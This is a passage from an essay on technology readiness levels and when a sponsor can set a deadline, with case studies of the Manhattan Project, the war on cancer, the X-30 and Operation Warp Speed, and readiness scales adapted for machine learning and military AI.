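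Which parts are necessary also depends on the design. If the field has a second candidate for winter storage at level 5, it no longer needs the one at level 3. It therefore makes sense to grade every complete design and take the best result. A young field may have no complete design, so nobody can list the necessary parts or grade the field, which is worse for a sponsor with a deadline than a low grade.

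The grade also depends on the goal. If the country agrees to burn some gas in winter, it no longer needs the level 3 technology, and the field becomes much readier without any new research.

### The argument for waiting

The case for using readiness to decide whether a field can have a deadline goes roughly like this:

1. A sponsor can promise a date only if someone can put an upper limit on the time the technology needs to mature.
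2. Nobody can set that limit until the critical technologies have worked in a relevant environment.
3. In this field, they haven't.
4. So the sponsor can't promise a date.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three need some qualification.

### Promising a date without fixing the goal

If the sponsor has fixed exactly what the program must deliver, promising a date requires an upper limit on how long the technology will take. The limit can be a probable one, such as a date with 80 percent confidence. If the goal can change, the sponsor can promise a date without knowing how long any particular technology will take. According to GAO, when a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia class submarine failed to mature as expected, the Navy's managers accepted an existing one. The requirements for the Army's Comanche helicopter mandated advanced sensors and avionics, so its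 managers had to wait for them.

Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) drew on about fifty case studies of military research and development. In almost all the outstanding programs, the developer had started with a very loose definition of the system. Detailed plans seldom lasted. Of six fighter planes that Klein's group studied, four got different engines, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role.

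A sponsor can relax the requirements only so far. A country can accept less gas than it wanted for the winter, but a crew can't return from orbit without a heat shield. If even the minimum acceptable version of the goal depends on an immature technology, the sponsor still needs to know how long that technology will take to mature.

### Setting a limit before a realistic test

GAO wrote in 1999 that only "a rare program" can start with a gap between its technology and its requirements and still finish on time and within budget. This supports the second premise, but it doesn't show that forecasts suddenly become possible at level 5 or 6. NASA programs that started at level 4 already had a wide but usable range of dates.

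Klein's data also suggest that forecasts improve gradually. He collected 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programs and divided each error by the time that actually remained, because errors tend to shrink toward the end simply as less time is left. The relative error fell very rapidly in five programs. In one, the estimates got worse after development began and didn't improve much until late. Eight programs are too few to establish a general rate, but nothing in the data suggests that forecasts are worthless until one particular test.

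A realistic test doesn't guarantee a good forecast. By the end of the war, engineers understood the principles behind almost all postwar airborne radars, but in ten of the twelve radar programs Klein examined, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Making radars reliable probably cost more than solving all their other problems combined.

The premise also assumes that engineers can learn from a test how the technology will perform in real use. The economist Richard Nelson thinks this ability largely explains why some fields advance much faster than others. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) gives the examples of wind tunnels for aircraft and pilot plants for chemical processes. In education, methods that worked in laboratory schools have been hard to duplicate elsewhere. Researchers can't describe a method precisely enough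 for others to copy it, they don't know which features of the original school mattered, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. A sponsor could see a teaching method pass something like a level 6 test and still know little about how it would work in other schools.

### Trying several approaches at once

If nobody knows how long one approach will take, a sponsor can pay for several at once, as the Manhattan Project did to produce material for its bombs. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought this made most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

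*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews Nelson's example of a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The sponsor builds one or more prototypes at once and then finishes a good design if there is one.

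| Prototypes built at once | Chance of finishing in 40 months | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58 months | $90 million |
| 2 | 64% | 51 months | $88 million |
| 3 | 78% | 46 months | $91 million |
| 5 | 92% | 42 months | $104 million |

The second prototype saves money because it makes an expensive poor design less likely. But every design in the example works eventually, and the slowest takes 70 months, so the upper limit is 70 months however many prototypes the sponsor builds. Parallel approaches improve the odds of an early finish, but someone must already know roughly how long success and failure take.

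The method also becomes expensive when each approach is unlikely to succeed. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, so a sponsor needs about 60 independent projects for a 95 percent chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that all 60 depend on one idea that has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that each project has a 10 percent chance of success if the idea is right. Each project still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 50 percent.

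### Immature or just unfunded

The third premise is about a particular field, and it can be true just because nobody has paid for the tests. GAO found in 1999 that the Defense Department typically didn't fund its research organizations to take a technology past level 5. Development for specific weapons received 79 percent of the department's research and development money, or $29.6 billion, while advanced technology development received $3.5 billion. If reaching level 6 takes serious money and a sponsor won't spend it until the technology has reached level 6, the technology won't advance.

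This is a good objection to requiring readiness before funding a field, but a weaker one to requiring it before setting a deadline, because a sponsor can pay for the next test without promising the whole system. Klein reports that a developer could test the novel parts of a jet engine for $5 million to $15 million and predict its final performance much better than from a design study. Without such tests, a sponsor might commit to the full engine and could still encounter serious problems after spending $150 million.

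Money helps less where people don't understand why their methods work. Nelson calls it "a poor bet" to pour resources into improving practice in such a field, because researchers have little to guide them and may wait a long time for an inconclusive result. He allows for exceptions. People learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins, because the treatment was well defined and they could see its effect.

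A sponsor should ask what earlier funding achieved. A field that has moved up a readiness level each time someone paid for a test is a much better candidate for a large program than one that has spent as much and still can't explain its failures.

### Running a program that may be late

With these corrections, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can promise a date with much confidence if a fixed goal needs a technology that has no substitute and has never worked outside a laboratory.

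A program that will probably miss its deadline may still be worth running. Suppose it costs $1 billion, has a 20 percent chance of finishing on time, and would then produce $10 billion in benefits. Even if a late result is worth nothing, the expected benefit is $2 billion, twice the cost. The sponsor should probably pay for it, but should also tell everyone else that it will most likely be late, because a missed date does the most damage when other people have relied on it and canceled their backup plans.

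### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

Readiness isn't the only possible test. In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg popularized the term "technological fix" for solving a social problem with technology instead of persuading people to change their behavior, as Pielke recounts in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz proposed a way to tell which problems suit this treatment. They contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Their rules are:

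- *The technology largely embodies the link from cause to effect.* A vaccine controls almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system.
- *People can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.* Parents, doctors, insurers and school districts can then agree on what to do.
- *A standardized technical core already exists, and research improves it.* Vaccines have had such a core for more than two centuries.

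Reading instruction does badly on all three rules. No method has won lasting, widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence of better results even over a century. Sarewitz says that when a problem doesn't meet the rules, sponsors should describe research on it as exploration that may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. In practice, that means not setting a deadline.

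The rules and the readiness scale can lead to opposite conclusions. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had made a vaccine against it, so a strict assessor would have assigned the vaccine a low readiness level and advised against setting a deadline. The vaccine did well under the rules, because vaccines had a long record and, as Pielke notes, researchers had studied the messenger RNA technique for decades. The first vaccinations came about a year after the first reports of the disease. The rules were the better guide here, largely because they apply to a whole approach, while a readiness level applies to a specific product.

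Pumped water storage has the opposite problem. It is at level 9, but a country that wants to store all its electricity this way will run out of suitable sites. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, scored it and four other storage technologies as solutions for a whole grid. They rated each technology low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) on each rule, and converted each rating p into a confidence value:

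confidence = 3p² − 2p³

They then multiplied the three values and took the cube root. A very low rating on one rule drags down the whole score, much as the weakest part does on the readiness scale. Pumped water rated medium on cause and effect, high on the technical core and low on ease of testing:

(0.5 × 0.896 × 0.104)^(1/3) = 0.36

Batteries rated medium on everything and scored 0.5, just meeting the cutoff. The other three scored below 0.2. A second formula, for a decision maker who urgently needs a solution, raised pumped water to 0.54, above the cutoff, even though the country would still have had too few sites.

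These scores have the same weakness as averages of readiness levels, because the numbers assigned to low, medium and high are arbitrary. If "low" counted as 0.4 instead of 0.2, pumped water would score 0.54, which is higher than batteries. Almudi and colleagues also thought that it was physically impossible to build batteries large enough for the job. Power companies have since installed very large ones, although no grid relies on batteries to get through a winter.

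Almudi and colleagues conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a theory to guide him or a standard device to improve. A field that fails the rules is a poor candidate for a deadline, but it could still advance unexpectedly.

Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, according to Hill, they favored research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Air capture fits the rules fairly well, since it removes the gas that causes the warming and engineers can measure how much it removes. But Romm (2023) judged that neither air capture nor the other main methods of carbon removal seemed particularly scalable. The rules don't cover scale or cost, and a readiness level can also leave out cost. Ford's Jaguar team,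 for example, rejected a night vision system at level 8 because it was too expensive.

Few fields would satisfy the rules as well as vaccination. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" and warned against drawing general lessons from them. The rules also don't include a timetable, so they can help a sponsor choose a problem but not set a deadline.

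### Chosen and imposed deadlines

How a sponsor should respond to low readiness depends on where the deadline comes from. A chosen deadline is one the sponsor sets and can move. Hughes had a chosen deadline for its satellite, and the company waited more than ten years for better solar cells. An imposed deadline comes from events outside the program, such as a planetary alignment or a rival's progress. A rival's progress is a common worry in AI alignment.

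When the sponsor can choose the deadline, low readiness is a good reason to wait, and waiting can save money. Scherer adds a slower option to the fighter example, in which the sponsor builds one prototype at a time and starts another only if the last was poor. With up to three attempts, the plane costs $80 million on average and takes 66 months. This is cheaper than any of the parallel plans but has only a 40 percent chance of finishing within 40 months. If a war were due to start in month 41, the sponsor would do better to spend $104 million on the plan with five prototypes.

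When a deadline is imposed, waiting for a technology to be ready only uses up the time available. The sponsor can lower the goal, gain time or start sooner. Climate policy shows how the first two work. Limiting warming to 1.5°C requires net-zero emissions worldwide by 2050, as Romm notes, and that deadline stands whether or not air capture is mature by then. Herman and Sovacool (2024) report that governments have turned to carbon removal as a backstop in case the move away from fossil fuels is too slow, although the performance of carbon removal lags behind their ambitions. Governments could gain time by cutting emissions faster with existing technology. They could also lower the goal, since they chose the 1.5°C limit themselves. A higher limit would allow a later date but would mean accepting more damage from warming.

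Starting sooner is often the cheapest of the three, if the sponsor notices the problem early enough. For a five-year plan with a deadline at the start of 2040, the margins for 80 percent confidence from the NASA data would let a level 6 program begin in late 2032 but require a level 4 program to begin in mid-2028. The less mature technology needs the earlier start, even though a gate would delay it. If the deadline is eight years away, a level 4 program is too late by this estimate, and the sponsor has to lower the goal, buy time or accept worse odds.

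## Past crash programs and the state of their science at the start

When President Nixon called for a campaign against cancer in 1971, he asked for the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", according to *Mission Possible*, an article from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering. Whether the atomic bomb and the Moon landing were good precedents for a cancer campaign depends on how much scientists knew when those programs began, which is easy to overestimate once a program has succeeded.

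A fairer grade uses only what people knew around when the sponsor approved the program. Nobody had a readiness scale in 1942 or 1971, so levels for those years are estimates based on NASA's later definitions. Another assessor could easily put them a level higher or lower.

Apollo is the easiest program to grade. By 1961, scientists had known the laws of motion and gravity for centuries, and von Braun could recommend a larger version of the kind of rocket that engineers knew best. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, meeting Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade.

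### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the strongest case against using readiness levels as a strict gate. It started with very immature technology and had an imposed deadline, because the government feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

Physicists had known since 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other atoms, they start a chain reaction. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, three large questions were still open in 1940: whether a chain reaction would work under any circumstances; whether anyone could separate uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, on a large scale; and whether the project could get enough sufficiently pure material. In late 1941 a scientific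 committee could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project.

President Roosevelt approved the program on June 17, 1942, before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. As the physicist Cameron Reed describes it, the plan cost $85 million and included plants for three ways of separating uranium, plus a reactor to make plutonium, a newly discovered element that might also work in a bomb. The reactor and the bomb were still ideas on paper, at about level 2.

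A few weeks earlier, the scientists in charge of the research had informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, according to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*. The first bomb was tested in July 1945, so the project took about 50 percent longer than predicted. That is a modest delay for a program starting so low on the scale, since even the NASA programs that started at level 4 slipped further on average.

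Roosevelt committed the money in stages, though. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942, and Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He therefore made his largest commitment after Fermi's team had answered the most basic open question.

In November, the Manhattan Project's managers decided to skip the pilot plants and build at full scale, before they knew whether a chain reaction would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, authorized the chemical company DuPont to start design and construction one day before the reaction succeeded, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which grew out of one of the project's uranium plants.

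A chain reaction in a reactor also didn't prove that a bomb would explode. In mid-December, Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, described the remaining doubts to the country's leaders in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). Bush reported that physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better. They thought plutonium would probably explode too, but couldn't be sure until they had made about half a kilogram of it. In six months, their estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb had grown from 5–10 kilograms to 25.

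Bush wrote that nobody could predict when production would begin, so he gave odds. If the project had first call on materials and workers, it had an extremely small chance of producing one bomb per month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The last estimate was wrong by only a few weeks, and the odds were more useful to a sponsor than the single date from May. His cost estimate was much worse. He expected the whole program to cost about $400 million, but the government eventually spent more than $2 billion.

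### Parallel routes and the crisis of 1944

Much of the extra money went into doing the same job in several ways. In the spring of 1942 James Conant, Bush's deputy, had to choose among four methods of making bomb material, three for uranium and one for plutonium. He couldn't tell which would be fastest. He wrote to Bush that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Conant recommended funding all four.

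Groves had a similar problem with quantities. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material a bomb would need, and they told him it was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

The managers dropped one uranium method, the centrifuge, that November and kept the others. They also worked on two main bomb designs. In the gun design, conventional explosives drive one piece of bomb material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surrounding a plutonium core must crush it symmetrically. Engineers had years of experience with guns but none with implosion, so at first only a small group worked on implosion, as a backup.

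By the spring of 1944 the project was in trouble with both uranium and plutonium. None of its methods was enriching uranium enough. In April the Los Alamos laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples. At that rate, two pieces of plutonium fired together in a gun would start to react before they met, and the bomb would fizzle. On July 17 the project gave up the plutonium gun, according to the Department of Energy. It then had no way to use its plutonium, and although the gun design was workable for uranium, it didn't have the enriched uranium it needed.

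The backups saved both routes. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks. He had also suggested reviving thermal diffusion, a uranium separation method the project had rejected early on, for a slight initial enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By April 1945, as Lenfle describes, the managers had stopped treating the uranium methods as competitors and connected three of them in series, each feeding the next.

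The last method in that series was electromagnetic separation. In 1942 a review committee had called it impractical at its existing capacity, because making a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 units. Funding only the committee's first choice would have left out a process that the final arrangement depended on.

In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6 and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

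The parallel routes helped so much because they had different weaknesses. Uranium-235 was hard to separate but suited a simple bomb, while plutonium was easier to separate but needed one that was very difficult to make. All the routes assumed that the material would explode, and extra plants wouldn't have helped if that was wrong. The physicists were fairly sure it was right.

The Manhattan Project is a counterexample to the rule that a program should wait for mature technology. Requiring technology readiness level 6 would have stopped the project in 1942 and still blocked the implosion bomb until the test of July 1945, less than a month before the bombing of Nagasaki. But the project also shows how expensive it is to ignore that requirement. Even with so much spending, the bomb came too late for its original purpose because Germany surrendered in May 1945.

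### The war on cancer

Nixon's cancer program had a much vaguer goal. The National Cancer Act, which he signed in December 1971, greatly increased research funding, and Memorial Sloan Kettering describes the act's aim as eradicating cancer. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, but that date was mostly a slogan.

The program's least mature critical technology is hard to name because nobody had a design for curing cancer in general. Brickley's *The 21st Century War on Cancer* traces the program to the idea that spending millions on new and better drugs would end the disease. Surgeons could already cure some tumors that they found early, and drugs were beginning to cure some childhood leukemias, so an advocate could point to techniques at level 9. But conquering cancer would also require a general treatment for tumors that had spread through the body,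 and that was at level 1 at best.

Some scientists objected that the basic knowledge was missing. The best-known version comes from Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist whose discoveries laid the foundations of recombinant DNA technology, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview*. Later accounts credit him with saying that an all-out effort would be like trying to land a man on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. They usually give no date or original source for the remark, so it is weaker evidence of opinion in 1971 than Bush's report is of opinion in 1942.

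Apollo's engineers could use Newton's laws to calculate a route to the Moon before anyone had flown it, so they knew what their rocket had to do. Cancer researchers had no comparable theory of what a drug had to do to a tumor. Researchers did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from the DNA of normal cells, an early step toward explaining how a healthy cell turns malignant.

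Sporn (1996), in *The war on cancer*, reviewed the results after 25 years. He found clear successes against childhood cancers, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer. But too many adults still died of the common cancers, and the large advances in molecular biology hadn't yet affected death rates.

He also thought researchers might have been slowed by concentrating on how fast tumor cells multiply, when patients die because tumors invade nearby tissue and spread to other organs. A readiness level can't reveal this kind of mistake, because a drug can perform as its designers intended at every level up to 9 and still not save most of the patients who take it.

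Brickley notes that even the strongest advocates soon admitted that victory was far off. In 2016 the government announced a new "Cancer Moonshot". Paying for more cancer research in 1971 was still reasonable. The main objection was to promising a victory that nobody knew how to plan.

### The X-30

The X-30 had firmer science behind it than the war on cancer, but it failed anyway. It was meant to be an experimental aircraft that would take off from a runway, fly into orbit without dropping any stages, and land on a runway. The Defense Department and NASA set up the program in December 1985, after a $5.5 million study concluded that the idea was feasible. In 1986 they expected to develop, build and flight-test the aircraft in seven years for about $3.1 billion, according to GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992).

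The engine was probably the least mature critical technology. For much of its climb, the X-30 would depend on a scramjet, a jet engine in which air flows through the combustion chamber faster than sound. American researchers had worked on scramjets since the 1950s but had never flown one.

The X-30's scramjets had to work up to about Mach 16, or 16 times the speed of sound. Even in 1992, no American facility could fully reproduce the conditions for a sustained test of a small engine module above Mach 8. Unlike satellite builders, the X-30's engineers had no good substitute for a flight test, so the aircraft was supposed to prove the technology it needed to fly. A generous assessor might have put the scramjet at technology readiness level 4 in 1985 and the complete aircraft at level 2.

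The first cost estimate was made without detailed analysis and assumed an aircraft of 50,000 pounds, about a seventh of the later goal. By November 1991 the design couldn't hold enough fuel to reach orbit. Program officials estimated that a version with enough fuel would weigh at least 550,000 pounds, which exceeded their limit of 425,000.

The engine had problems at low speed too. It was supposed to switch to a ramjet, a simpler relative of the scramjet, at Mach 3, but the first ramjet design couldn't accelerate the aircraft past that speed. The contractors had worked out their airflow and fuel requirements separately, before they began working together, and hadn't shared them. An assessor who graded only the individual parts could have missed this problem, but one who also graded their integration might have caught it.

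The schedule made the weight problem harder to solve. The program had planned to develop several advanced materials to keep the aircraft light, but managers dropped some of them, partly because the plan to start building in April 1993 left too little time.

The X-30 also had few ways to succeed. *Round Trip to Orbit*, a 1989 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that it needed several major advances to work together. GAO lists five critical technologies:

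- the air-breathing engine
- light materials that resist heat
- an engine and airframe designed as one unit
- computer models of airflow
- hydrogen as both fuel and coolant

If each of the five had an independent 80 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all of them would be ready was 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The Manhattan Project also needed several things to work together, but it could try more than one combination.

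Managers of the National Aero-Space Plane program set 38 milestones to complete before deciding whether to build the aircraft, the X-30. By June 1992, they expected to have finished only 17 when the decision came due in September 1993. The estimated cost had risen to as much as $17 billion. GAO advised delaying the decision, and officials postponed it, according to GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993). The government canceled the X-30 in 1993 without completing a prototype, according to Wikipedia's *Rockwell X-30*.

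The gate worked in the sense that the agencies learned, before paying to build the aircraft, that it wasn't ready. By then they had received almost $1.7 billion. Program officials blamed budget cuts for many of the delays. For fiscal years 1992 and 1993, they got $355 million of the $607 million they had expected. Full funding would have paid for more tests, but it probably wouldn't have kept the program on its original schedule, since by 1992 the technology phase alone was already about five years behind the 1986 plan.

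### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines, with the first available by January 2021. The program met that date, since Americans received the first doses on December 14, 2020, but producing the full 300 million took longer. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

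Warp Speed produced a vaccine in seven months, but much of the progress up the readiness scale came before the program started. Companies began the first human trials in March 2020. Warp Speed then selected candidates that already had strong laboratory and animal data or early results from people. The US health department's own readiness scale for medicines places the first safety trials in people at level 6. The leading candidates were therefore partway through level 6 when the program was announced, although a strict assessor would have graded them much lower in January.

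The basic science was also well developed. Researchers knew that a vaccine had to teach the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The three main options were to inject the purified protein, as in existing hepatitis B vaccines, to deliver genetic instructions for making it as messenger RNA, or to deliver those instructions inside a harmless carrier virus. Neither way of delivering instructions had been used in a licensed vaccine, but companies had studied both for other diseases. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its method and saw no need for separate ones on its COVID-19 vaccine.

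A sponsor who chose by maturity would have picked the purified protein. GAO graded the six candidates in January 2021, and the result was the reverse of what that sponsor would have expected:

| Type of vaccine | In a licensed vaccine before? | Level of its two candidates in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | No | 8 and 8 |
| Carrier virus | No | 7 and 7 |
| Purified protein | Yes | 6 and 6 |

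The newer methods were easier to adapt to a new virus, an advantage that a record of past use doesn't measure. Warp Speed didn't have to predict which method would work best because it backed all three, much as Conant had backed four ways of making bomb material.

The companies also saved time by overlapping steps they normally take in order. They ran different phases of their trials at once and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The government took on some of the financial risk, and by the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. One company spent three weeks reviewing its data before the final phase of trials, instead of the six months it might normally have taken.

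All six companies still did the most important check, which was to test their vaccine for safety in a small number of people before giving it to thousands. Groves had been willing to build whole factories before anyone had proved the process, which risked wasting money. An unsafe vaccine injures people, and a crash program can usually take much larger risks with its budget than with its users.

### What a few famous cases can support

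| Program and approval | Goal and first date | Least mature critical technology at approval | Basic science at approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1942 | Six atomic bombs by July 1944 | Plutonium reactor and the bomb, about level 2 | Physicists understood fission but hadn't shown a chain reaction | First test in July 1945, at about five times the cost estimated in December 1942 |
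| War on cancer, December 1971 | Eradicate cancer; no firm date | General treatment for cancers that have spread, level 1 at best | Nobody could explain how most cancers start | Cures for some cancers; common adult cancers still killed many people in 1996 |
| X-30, December 1985 | Runway-to-orbit aircraft, flight-tested within seven years | Scramjet, about level 4; complete aircraft, about level 2 | Mostly known, but hard to test at full speed | Canceled in 1993 without a prototype |
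| Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | Vaccine types never licensed before; leading candidates partway through level 6 | Researchers knew the target and several ways to reach it | First doses in December 2020 |

The starting readiness level doesn't separate the successes from the failures among these programs. The Manhattan Project and the X-30 both started at about level 2, but only the Manhattan Project succeeded. The state of the basic science separates them slightly better, since the program with the least basic science had the least chance of achieving what was promised, but it can't explain why the X-30 failed.

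The successful programs, the bomb and the vaccines, also had several routes, a national emergency and almost as much money as they could use, whereas the X-30 had one design after its contractors merged, no emergency and a shrinking budget. Any of these differences could account for the results, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

The cases are also not a random sample. Lenfle studied the Manhattan Project because economists had long cited it to show the value of pursuing several routes in parallel. He also notes that organizations usually keep their most innovative projects confidential, so a researcher can't easily find a typical one. In another paper, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), he and a co-author argue that the atomic bomb and first ballistic missile projects achieved the seemingly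 impossible by breaking the rule that projects should finish one phase before starting the next. This is a fair argument against treating the rule as universal, but both examples succeeded, and a sponsor would also need to know how many projects broke the rule and failed.

People probably remember the successes better than the failures, and even a moderate bias of this kind can badly mislead a sponsor. Suppose 20 crash programs start at level 2 and two succeed, a success rate of 10 percent. If people remember both successes but only three of the 18 failures, the success rate among the programs they remember is 40 percent.

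The grades are uncertain too, because anyone who assigns them today knows how the programs ended. Documents from the time limit this bias. Bush recorded the physicists' estimate of 95 percent before anyone could check it, so hindsight can't have raised it. But the people who wrote such documents could be wrong or self-interested. An assessor who had only the 1985 feasibility study might have graded the X-30 too generously, and one who listened only to the sponsors of the cancer program might have thought a cure was close.

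One success from level 2 shows that a crash program can start there and work, but it is very weak evidence about the odds. A sponsor who cites the Manhattan Project should be able to say which of its advantages the new program shares. The most important advantages are probably a second, independent route and enough money to pursue both routes.

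## Readiness scales for machine learning and for alignment techniques

A sponsor who wanted a crash program for AI alignment would need to know how mature the field's techniques are. Several research groups have adapted the readiness scale for AI, but they mostly grade products, such as a program that looks for tumors in tissue samples. There seems to be no established scale for alignment techniques. The product scales are still useful because they deal with technologies that change after release and with claims that go beyond what tests have shown.

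### Levels for machine learning

A machine learning system learns its behavior from data, so engineers can't fully specify that behavior in code. It may do well on test data and then fail when the data change. In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) argued that developers were rushing such systems into use. They proposed ten readiness levels, based partly on spacecraft engineering.

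| Level | The team's work | The review |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Develops an idea and its mathematics, perhaps without data | The head of the research team decides alone |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers check the science |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests the method on simulated data or public benchmarks | Results must be documented and reproducible |
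| 3. System development | Turns rough research code into a sound prototype | Engineers join the researchers |
| 4. Proof of concept | Tries real data from a possible use | Covers usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Hands the technology over to product developers | Covers the product's requirements |
| 6. Application development | Writes product-quality code and tests it on hostile inputs | Covers code quality and legal compliance |
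| 7. Integration | Connects the technology to existing systems | Covers the flow of data and the tests |
| 8. Mission-ready | Tests the finished system under expected conditions | Everyone with a stake has a representative |
| 9. Deployment | Monitors the system in use | Owners repeat the review regularly |

Level 0, which NASA's scale leaves out, covers ideas that nobody has tried yet. As in NASA's method, a system gets the level of its least mature part.

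The biggest change is that a technology can move back down the scale in the ordinary course of work, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A team might return from level 3 to level 2 because it finds it needs more research, or from level 5 to level 4 because reviewers found a gap. Some switchbacks are compulsory. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, the system must return to level 7 or lower and pass the later reviews again.

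In an earlier version of the paper, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a switchback in a camera network that records meteors. The team's model distinguished meteors from planes, clouds and birds. At level 8, the team tried a method that let the model learn from a decade of unlabeled recordings. It looked promising but needed more work, so they moved the method back to level 7 for the next version and went ahead with the rest of the system.

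NASA's practitioners disagreed about whether a proven vehicle loses its readiness level when engineers replace one part. Lavin and colleagues hold that a machine learning system does lose its level, which makes sense because a small change in one component can affect the whole system. This rule would have large consequences for alignment because AI companies often replace their leading models, and a technique proven on the old model would need new tests on each replacement.

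Lavin and colleagues also doubt that a team can list the dangerous conditions in advance, as NASA's assessors do when they define a relevant environment. They call problems with real-world data "impossible to anticipate and design for". They recommend running a new model on live data for a while without acting on its output, then monitoring it closely after release. This works well when failures happen often enough to be noticed and are minor enough to recover from.

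Their evidence is a set of case studies by people who used the levels and liked them. None compares a project that used the levels with a similar one that didn't, so the studies show that teams can use the scale but not how much it helps.

### Readiness depends on how much a technology claims to do

A program that translates weather reports is much easier to perfect than one that translates anything. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore grade an AI technology's readiness together with its generality, the range of tasks and situations it can handle. They introduced the method in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021) and extended it to more technologies a year later.

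In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) chart each technology's readiness level against its generality. Readiness usually falls as generality increases. A steep drop shows where the hard problem is, and they consider a technology with a flatter line more promising. They found that only narrow technologies had reached the high levels. That finding is out of date, since general-purpose chatbots are now ordinary products, but the method still works.

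Under the grading rule that Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) set out in *RAIL*, assessors grade the ability a team claims, even if the team has tested only a narrower one. A broad claim therefore usually gets a lower level than a claim limited to what the team has tested.

They combine this with limits for known gaps:

final level = the lowest of (the level the tests support, the limits set by known gaps)

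A gap can be in the system's specification, its learning method, the expert knowledge it needs, or its data, which may be missing, poor in quality or not legal to use. For example, if it's unclear whether a hospital has the right to use its patient records, good test results can't raise the system's readiness level above the limit for that gap.

Assessors also need a rule for missing information. Vasquez and colleagues lower a grade only if there is positive evidence of a gap, so a vague description can get a higher grade than a candid one. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a medical review that uses levels adapted for machine learning, instead assigns the lower of two neighboring levels when a study reports too little to choose between them. A sponsor with a deadline should prefer the medical review's rule, because overestimating readiness would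 do more damage than underestimating it.

### Alignment as a condition for military AI

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, come closer to alignment. They argue that a military AI system could reach level 7, with a working prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. So they add five conditions that a system must meet before it goes into the field:

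- *Alignment.* Its behavior fits the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- *Justified confidence.* Tests in many conditions give good reason to trust it.
- *Governance.* Someone is accountable for it, monitors it and can shut it off.
- *Data readiness.* Its training data cover the situations it will meet.
- *Human readiness.* Its operators know how to use it and when to doubt it.

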